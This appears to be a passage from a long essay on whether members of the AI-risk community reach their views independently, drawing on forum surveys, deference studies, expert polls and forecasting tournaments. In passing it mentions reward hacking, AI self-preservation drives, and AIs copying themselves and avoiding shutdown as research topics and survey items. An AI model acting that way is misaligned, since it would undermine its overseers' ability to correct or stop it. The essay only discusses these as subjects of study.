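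The neglect depended on how complicated the problem was. With only two computers and one average, the median score was 0. When subjects had to deal with both the signals themselves and the averages, the vast majority answered correctly even with four computers. So people can do the arithmetic, but they mainly struggle to notice that they need to. The subjects in Bonn had a diagram that showed where each message came from. Someone reading an AI forum has many more messages to compare and usually no such diagram.

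## What members of the AI risk community read and whom they follow

Tracing the AI risk community's ideas to their sources would require knowing what each member read and whose opinions they adopted. Forum users have surveyed one another about both. For working researchers, the evidence is mostly what individuals have said about their own careers.

### How many forum users have read the Sequences

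Volunteers ran eleven surveys of LessWrong users between 2009 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 558 respondents and the 2024 survey had 279. Both included a question about how much of Yudkowsky's Sequences respondents had read.

| Amount of the Sequences read | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all | 41.1% | 38.2% |
| About three quarters | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| About half | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| A quarter or less | 21.1% | 26.4% |
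| Only the selected highlights | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| None | 9.6% | 9.2% |

About two in five respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences, which run to hundreds of essays, and one in ten had read none.

Many respondents also found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. It was the most common route to the forum in both years, accounting for 28.5% of respondents in 2023 and 21.9% in 2024. Scott Alexander's blog came second, with 16.3% and 17.3%. Alexander ran some of the forum's early surveys and wrote for it before he started the blog, so the blog shares the forum's origins. Among people who had joined within the past year, the two routes were almost level in 2024, but that comparison rests on 17 people.

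The respondents have probably read more than typical LessWrong users. In 2024, 27% of them had written a post that reached the front page, and the survey's organiser did not believe this was true of users in general. More than half had taken an earlier survey. Recent surveys have drawn fewer people than the 3,083 who responded in 2016, so they may be reaching mainly the most loyal users.

These figures put only very loose limits on the effective number of judges. In the opinion leader model, voters who copy an equally competent leader with probability π have an error correlation of π². Suppose everyone who had read nearly all of the Sequences copied Yudkowsky's view of AI risk and nobody else did. With the 2024 figures, π would be 0.41, the error correlation 0.17 and the averaging ceiling about six judges. If everyone who had read any part copied him, the ceiling would be 1.2. Neither assumption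 is realistic, since people can read the Sequences and reject his view, and people who have never read them can learn the arguments from those who have.

### Forum users and working researchers

Most people who answer the LessWrong surveys don't work on AI. In 2024, 15.4% gave AI as their field of work or study, about the same share as in 2023. When asked whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, 23.8% said yes and 28.8% said "sorta". The survey's organiser skips most LessWrong posts about AI. Figures on what LessWrong users read may therefore be much too high or too low for safety researchers.

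Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports, without giving a number, that many of the field's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and fiction with their decision to join it. However, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, thinks that many active safety researchers, perhaps most, know Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments but accept only parts of them. The commenter's examples include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

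These accounts are compatible, because a book can persuade someone to enter a field even if their later work leads them to reject half of its arguments. An analyst would want to know which half they rejected, and whether different researchers rejected different parts.

Newer researchers often enter the field through training programmes such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Researchers who enter this way may learn the subject from a mentor and a list of recent papers without reading *Superintelligence*.

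A researcher who has never read Bostrom or Yudkowsky could still inherit their ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from their work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper that turned their concerns into five research problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Much of today's work on alignment, control and interpretability grew out of that agenda.

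How much error newcomers inherit this way depends on the kind of claim. Researchers can produce reward hacking in existing systems and measure it, so a newcomer with a false belief about how it works will probably lose that belief. It is much harder to test the assumption that these five problems are the ones that decide whether AI causes a catastrophe. A researcher could spend years doing careful experiments on reward hacking and never have a reason to question that assumption.

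### Whom forum users followed on AI timelines

The most direct evidence on whom people follow is a survey from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the responses of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They named the three people they deferred to most, in order, on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach or pass human abilities. Respondents could also name themselves if they relied on their own "inside view", or independent impression.

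Respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, and both answers were at least twice as common as any other. Cotra then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy and had written a long forecast known as "bio anchors", which uses the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

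Yudkowsky was thus only one of several sources on this question, even among users of a forum he had founded. But Clarke put Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and the bio anchors report in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A second cluster contained Yudkowsky and his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and another contained only Kokotajlo. Clarke described this as one of several reasonable ways to group the answers.

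More respondents claimed an inside view than Clarke had expected. He suggested that people with their own views had more reason to respond, since having them was "cool". A commenter added that even an anonymous respondent might not want to admit having no independent view, so the survey may show whom people *claim* to defer to.

One respondent later couldn't remember whether they had claimed an inside view, but thought they probably had. They said that what they really had was confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. They knew that Cotra expected transformative AI around 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo expected it within five to seven years. Both forecasts had influenced them more than if they had been seeing them for the first time.

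The 91 volunteers may not represent forum users, let alone researchers. Other groups relied on different sources. A commenter pointed out that the research organisation Epoch, in its own weighting of published forecasts, gave the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus more weight than the volunteers did, and gave Cotra less.

### An effective number for the deference survey

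If we treat each source's share of the community's attention as its influence, s, the effective number of judges is 1/Σs². The relative weights below are invented, but they fit the order Clarke reported. Cotra gets 4; Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky get 2 each; and twelve minor sources get 1 each. This calculation leaves out the respondents' own views for now.

The weights add up to 24 and their squares to 44, so if all 17 sources were independent, the effective number of judges would be 24²/44, or 13.1. If Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky shared one opinion, it would have a weight of 8. The squares would add up to 84, and the effective number would fall to 6.9.

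| Assumption about the sources | Effective number |
|---|---|
| All 17 are independent | 13.1 |
| Errors of Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky have a correlation of 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky hold one opinion | 6.9 |
| Six of the minor sources hold that opinion too | 2.7 |

The last row is there because Clarke suspected that some of the minor sources deferred to people in the main clusters. A survey of direct influences alone can't detect this. If a respondent defers to a friend who defers to Cotra, the respondent names the friend, who then looks like another independent judge.

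Respondents' inside views can raise or lower the effective number of judges. Suppose thirty respondents relied on themselves and together had a weight of 4, the same as Cotra's. If their views were independent of one another and of everyone else's, they would raise the number from 6.9 to 9.3. If all thirty had instead absorbed the opinion of Cotra's cluster without noticing, the number would fall to 4.8. So respondents' doubts about their own inside views matter about as much as how the leading names are grouped.

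All of these figures concern timelines, and an effective number of judges on timelines needn't apply to the question of how dangerous AI will be. Someone may take her timeline from Cotra and her view of the danger from Yudkowsky. The figures also describe 2022, and the public evidence has changed a great deal since then.

### The charge of monoculture

Critics often argue that the AI risk community is an intellectual monoculture. One of the most detailed studies behind this charge is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published in *First Monday* in April 2024. It describes an "epistemic community" whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four places where that community forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

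Ahmed and her co-authors illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums that discuss the same ideas, goes to work for a company that builds language models, and spends her spare time on safety papers posted to the forums. Each step seems to her to add new support for her beliefs. An outsider who counted her student group, forums and colleagues as three sources would count many of the same people and texts three times.

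*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this study as evidence of "epistemic monoculture risks" and says that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check even a close-knit group's claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) also calls the community dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and a history mainly outside universities. It cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field to seven older, overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. If Gebru and Torres are right, the founding texts also share intellectual origins.

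All of this concerns ancestry and social ties. The study by Ahmed and her co-authors gives reasons to expect correlated errors, but it didn't measure anyone's errors.

Transformer adds two reasons, one of which is money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups that work on advanced AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) Effective altruist donors also pay for much of the training of new researchers. The most followed forecaster of 2022 worked at Open Philanthropy, which was therefore also one of the main sources of income for the people who followed her. A funder can choose to support people who disagree with it, but if it mostly supports those whose arguments it finds convincing, the researchers who remain in the field will have been selected on the same basis.

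The other is that researchers inside and outside the community see little of each other's work before publication. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

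This has caused at least one visible problem. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, keep reinventing existing methods. If nobody in a group has read the research in a neighbouring field, they will all leave out the same things. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided, and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the funders associated with them.

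A shared mistake in the founding arguments would be better evidence of monoculture than any social tie. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, described a possible one in *On Classic Arguments for AI Discontinuities*. He argued that the classic arguments don't properly separate a sudden jump *to* human-level AI from a sudden jump *from* human-level AI to superintelligence. In his view, they assume the first while arguing for the second, and so overestimate the chance of a catastrophic leap.

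If Garfinkel is right, many readers had accepted the same error for years. But an insider found it, which would be unlikely in a true monoculture. The forum post that cites his argument suggests that other shared assumptions remain unnoticed. It also warns that a person's first encounter with the subject may influence her later intuitions even if she rejects what she read. Someone who first met AI risk as a story about a machine that improves itself overnight may keep asking how to prevent that, and think less about slower ways people could lose control.

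### Researchers who arrived separately

The charge of monoculture would be weaker if people had reached similar conclusions independently. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which increasingly capable machines come to dominate people. Wiener could not have got this concern from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or LessWrong. But his example is weaker evidence that today's researchers reached it independently, because nearly all of them started work after the founding texts had appeared.

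One safety researcher, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, objected to the forum post on these grounds. They had entered the field before reading *Superintelligence* and despite disliking MIRI's approach. Their background in numerical algorithms gave them the habit of asking how well an argument holds up when every quantity in it is slightly wrong. After applying that test, they thought many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's intuitions needed some fixing but weren't especially hard to fix.

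This counts for a good deal by the standard of the earlier section on checking arguments, because the researcher used a test that the authors hadn't used and that the arguments could have failed. But the researcher also said that they had begun to think about the subject in detail while working with other safety researchers, and that they hadn't held developed views of their own for long before they spent months talking with Christiano. When asked whether many others had come to the field from outside the Yudkowsky and Bostrom tradition, they said that part of their job was to produce such people.

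Conversation of this kind reduces independence. In the earlier example, an outsider whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 with those of 100 insiders could add 0.71 effective judges. If a few years of working with insiders raised that correlation to 0.4, he could add at most 0.16. A record of his views from before he joined would keep its value, which is one reason to ask newcomers for their estimates in their first week.

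People who argue that some experts came to worry about AI risk independently often cite three eminent computer scientists, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Russell is the least independent of the three. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* came out, and his book *Human Compatible* (2019) discusses both Bostrom's arguments and Wiener's warning. A forum commenter describes him as well aware of Bostrom and MIRI, but with different detailed views and a much stronger grounding in machine learning. He may be more a critical reader of the founding texts than an independent discoverer of the problem.

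Hinton and Bengio spent decades building the methods behind modern AI before they began to warn about it publicly in 2023. Hinton has explained his change of mind by pointing out that many copies of one digital model can learn different things and then share them all at once, which human brains can't do. Bengio dates his to the months after ChatGPT appeared. Neither explanation depends on the Sequences, and both men could judge the new systems with knowledge that few forum users have.

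Hinton and Bengio are only partly independent judges. They responded to the same few systems and have worked closely together for much of their careers. By 2023 they had also had many years to hear the founding arguments from others. Krueger, for instance, who posts on LessWrong, is a professor at Bengio's university. But they could have copied those arguments much earlier, so the timing suggests that new evidence played a large part. A community whose members have all read the same books needs such evidence most. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and saw the same systems, dismisses the danger, so their common background didn't determine their views either.

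### What other AI experts know and believe

Experts who know little of the founding texts provide another comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about one in ten replied. He asked how well they knew several ideas from machine learning and AI safety.

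Two of the safety ideas work as a rough test of exposure to the founding texts. One is instrumental convergence, the name for Bostrom's argument about why AIs would protect themselves and acquire resources. The other is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what goals to give a powerful machine. Among all the experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence and 77% had at most heard of coherent extrapolated volition. For academics the shares were 70% and 80%. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it, as the detailed results imply.)

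Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% of the experts agreed while knowing next to nothing about instrumental convergence, so their concern can't have come from a close reading of Bostrom.

The concern was mild, however. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. The concern was also not necessarily independent of the community. By then hundreds of scientists and public figures had signed a widely reported statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and an expert could have picked up the conclusion from the news without encountering any of the arguments.

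Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and those in the other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. The first group knew less about safety research. The average answers of three professions, on a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, were as follows:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
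|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professions differ most on how serious the danger is and whether people could simply switch a machine off. They differ surprisingly little on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is close to the claim the founding texts made famous. Academics who had barely heard of instrumental convergence were nearly as willing as others to accept something like its conclusion. The idea may be plausible to anyone who thinks about it, or it may just have spread without its name.

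Every average in the first column is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. They may well share mentors and reading lists, so the column probably describes one small school of thought.

Field concludes that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts, and that explaining those concepts better should therefore come first. People may become concerned when they learn the arguments, which would explain the correlation. But it would also appear if people who find the basic idea implausible stop reading early. In that case, the safety researchers' strong agreement adds less evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges would.

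### Saying whom one defers to

Members of the community have noticed the problem of double counting. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that advertised the deference survey, suggested that few people who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves. If so, everyone may be treating everyone else's forecasts as independent when they all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people", where ten is only an example. The post asked people to say where their numbers came from and to ask others the same.

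It gave sample answers. A person might say that she put her own numbers into the bio anchors framework after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but hadn't decided whether she believed the framework's assumptions. Or she might say that she deferred to Cotra, who seemed to have thought about it most. A listener learns from the first answer that the numbers are hers but the method is shared, and from the second that he shouldn't count her as another judge.

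Forum users also distinguish a person's independent impression from her all-things-considered view, which gives weight to what others believe. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide for her own decisions, but independent impressions are much more useful to someone combining many people's opinions.

Suppose an expert puts a risk at 40%, and 100 members each report an estimate that gives equal weight to hers and to their own impression. If the impressions are independent and everyone is equally accurate, the average of the members' reports is only about as accurate as the average of four independent judges, because half of it is the expert's opinion. But if the members disclose whose estimate they used and how much weight they gave it, an analyst can work out each member's own impression. For example, a member who reports 30% must have had an impression of 20%. The analyst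 can then count the expert once alongside the 100 impressions, which gives 101 independent judges.

Forecasters who name their sources should also help listeners notice when they are hearing the same information again. In the experiment with students in Bonn, most people could correct for repeated information but failed to notice that they needed to.

Some members say how much deferring to others would change their forecasts. In *broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in less than two and a half years and 50% in less than five. The forecaster adds that deferring to other experts wouldn't lengthen these timelines by much, so readers can tell that the estimate is close to the forecaster's own impression.

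The practice is hard to enforce. A commenter on the original post had spent a year asking people whose timelines they were using, and often got no answer. The commenter also described a case from around 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They believed it because clever people they trusted were saying so, and some of those people had it from others who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The forecasts therefore had a single source, and he turned out to be right about a year later. It would have been wrong to dismiss the forecast for having only one source, but anyone who believed it because they counted a dozen separate forecasts would have been right by luck.

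People can also share errors by reacting against the same person, which another commenter called anti-deference. If the AI critic Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce human-level AI, members who distrust him may expect it sooner as a result. Suppose Marcus's forecast is ten years too late, and every member responds by moving their own forecast earlier by a tenth of that, or one year. This adds the same one-year error to all their forecasts. None of them would name Marcus as someone they follow, so a survey about deference would miss his influence.

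Another difficulty is how to define deferring. Forum users say a person defers when she gives weight to what someone believes without engaging with the reasons. If she hears an argument and finds it convincing, the resulting view counts as an independent impression. One commenter objected that this is often still deference, because a listener who thinks she is responding to technical reasons may really be responding to the person who gives them. The reasons she hears are also filtered, since people who believe a conclusion seldom volunteer the best arguments against it.

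People who had all checked the same essay could each truthfully report an independent impression in this sense without being independent judges. To count the independent judges among them, an outsider would have to ask which arguments they had relied on, as well as whom they trusted.

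## What AI forecasts show about the community's shared errors

Records of what people have read and surveys of whom they defer to indicate where shared errors might come from, but not how large they are. Forecasts help estimate their size. Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so analysts can see only how far people's estimates of it differ. But some shorter-term forecasts, such as those of AI test scores a year ahead, can now be compared with the actual results.

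### The community's estimates of the risk

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half fell between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people (15%) answered 70% or more, which pulled the mean above the median.

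The answers also depend on who was invited. One commenter thought the people invited represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another named five camps outside the dominant cluster, including MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and an attendee replied that about half of those camps were decently represented. If the missing camps would have contradicted a shared error, their absence makes that error harder to notice.

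The best-known earlier survey is Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

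### Why wide disagreement doesn't prove independence

A shared error moves every answer to a question by the same amount, so disagreement shows only private error. The 59 answers could be just as far apart if one common mistake had raised them all. Their wide spread does suggest that the people who gave them didn't all copy one essay.

A sensitivity calculation shows how much this matters. It uses log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], because probabilities near 0% or 100% have little room to move. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 25% has −1.1 and 5% has −2.9. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

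The effective number of judges can be at most 1 plus the private error variance divided by the shared error variance. If the standard deviation of private errors is 1.5, the maximum is 10 when the standard deviation of the shared error is 0.5, and about 1.6 when it is 2.

The summit survey gives a similar private spread. The middle half of its answers ran from 14% to 50%, or −1.82 to 0 in log-odds. The middle half of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 1.82/1.35, or about 1.35.

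| Typical shared error, in log-odds | Truth, if a median of 25% is off by that much | Ceiling, private spread 1.5 | Ceiling, private spread 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% or 35% | 10 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 11% or 48% | 3.25 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4% or 71% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Treating the 59 respondents as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 32% for the true risk. With a typical shared error of 1, the interval would be about 4% to 71%. The survey answers fit both intervals because they don't determine the size of the shared error.

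Some of the spread may come from differences in how people read the questions rather than disagreement about the risk. One summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. In Bensinger's survey, one person answered 50% to the question about AI systems' behaviour, then added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%. The two answers differ by 1.7 in log-odds, more than the standard deviation of the whole summit survey. If differences in reading account for a third of the variance among summit respondents, the ceiling on the effective number of judges at a shared error of 1 falls from 2.8 to 2.2.

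Some of the spread is also between workplaces rather than individuals. In Bensinger's breakdown of the same question, the five respondents from MIRI had a median of 70%, while those from the other named organisations had a median of 26%, a gap of 1.9 in log-odds. The two medians can't both be right, so colleagues in at least one of these groups probably share an error. Anyone who pooled all the responses would mistake that shared error for errors private to each respondent.

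Question wording can shift a whole group's answers. A survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, published around the same time as Bensinger's, had 75 respondents from an overlapping population. Its median probability for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's, even though its question also covered misuse. Its respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, and fewer of them worked at MIRI than in Bensinger's survey. The medians differ by 1.35 in log-odds, so wording and recruitment alone could produce a shared error of about 1 in log-odds, apart from any effect of what respondents had read.

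### Specialists and superforecasters

Comparing groups with different backgrounds can expose errors that the members of one group share. The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 specialists in AI or other sources of catastrophic risk and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

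Participants made their own forecasts, then exchanged reasons in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the last row compares AI specialists with superforecasters.

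| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two medians for extinction caused by AI are 2.1 apart in log-odds, so at least one of them must be off by 1.05 or more. Since a median removes most private error, most of that error must be shared by the group's members. If an error of this size were typical of the AI risk community, the ceiling on its effective number of judges would be about 2.6. But the comparison doesn't show which group is wrong. If the truth were 1.1%, halfway between the medians in log-odds, both would be off by the same amount in opposite directions.

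The comparison also doesn't reveal errors that both groups share. Their briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, most of whom either had considered views or were used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could shift both groups' medians in the same direction.

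The groups also weren't fully separate, since about 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Specialists were more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who finished may have been unusually willing to take strange scenarios seriously.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from engineered diseases and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster could explain this more easily than knowledge of AI could. If a community attracts people with this tendency, it would raise all their estimates, even if they had learned about AI from different sources.

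*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when no result would soon show they were wrong. Bensinger had made a similar mistake about his own colleagues. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from too little technical research above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 in his survey did.

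Participants gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of movement. They exchanged written comments instead of talking, and one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then. Others complained that notes were hasty and that there were too many questions to discuss any properly.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which gave 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics a better chance to persuade one another. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

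| Group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds, and not all of that came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave as their reason that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. (The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap says little about how far apart typical experts are.)

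Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also mostly agree that the technology will arrive. The median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. The concerned group's median probability of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in wellbeing, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

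The institute traces much of the difference to two habits of reasoning. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. If a habit like this is mistaken, eleven careful people who share it could provide little more evidence on the most important question than one of them would alone.

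The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. The crux expected to bring the two groups closest together was whether an evaluator such as METR would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new information. That is sensible for each person, but if many people respond to the same few peers, an outsider who counts how many changed their minds will count some of the evidence several times.

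### Near-term questions with known answers

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

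| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists forecast all four outcomes more accurately, but both groups thought each one less likely than not. People from different traditions therefore shared these errors, which may be close to a single error because the same advances in language models raised all four results.

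On climate technology, both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against predictions of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe something to a general expectation of rapid progress, as well as to knowledge of AI. (The climate specialists and AI specialists were different people.)

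Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, so pooling removed a good deal of error that the participants didn't share. The standard deviation here is that of individuals' accuracy scores, so the improvement can't be converted into an effective number of judges. Even the pooled forecasts were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

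The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so these results don't help in deciding whose estimates of extinction risk to believe.

The institute's current study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. This split implies that the experts are overconfident.

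If each expert's stated uncertainty were accurate, it would match her average squared error. Disagreement between experts measures only the part of that error that they don't share. When the disagreement is as large as the stated uncertainty, accurate ranges would leave no room for shared error, and the average of a large panel would be exactly right every time. No panel can predict the future that well, so the experts' ranges must be too narrow. They leave out shared error, including surprises that nobody could have predicted.

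In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The test is small, but the median expert still expected this score years too late.

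Experts and superforecasters have since moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026, on a scale of AI's expected impact by 2040 where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Both groups probably responded to the same news, so their agreement is now a little less informative than if they had relied on different evidence.

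### How the community's own forecasters did

The panels include many people outside the AI risk community. A better sample of the community comes from a survey around the start of 2025 by AI Digest, which recruited 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with the results:

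| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
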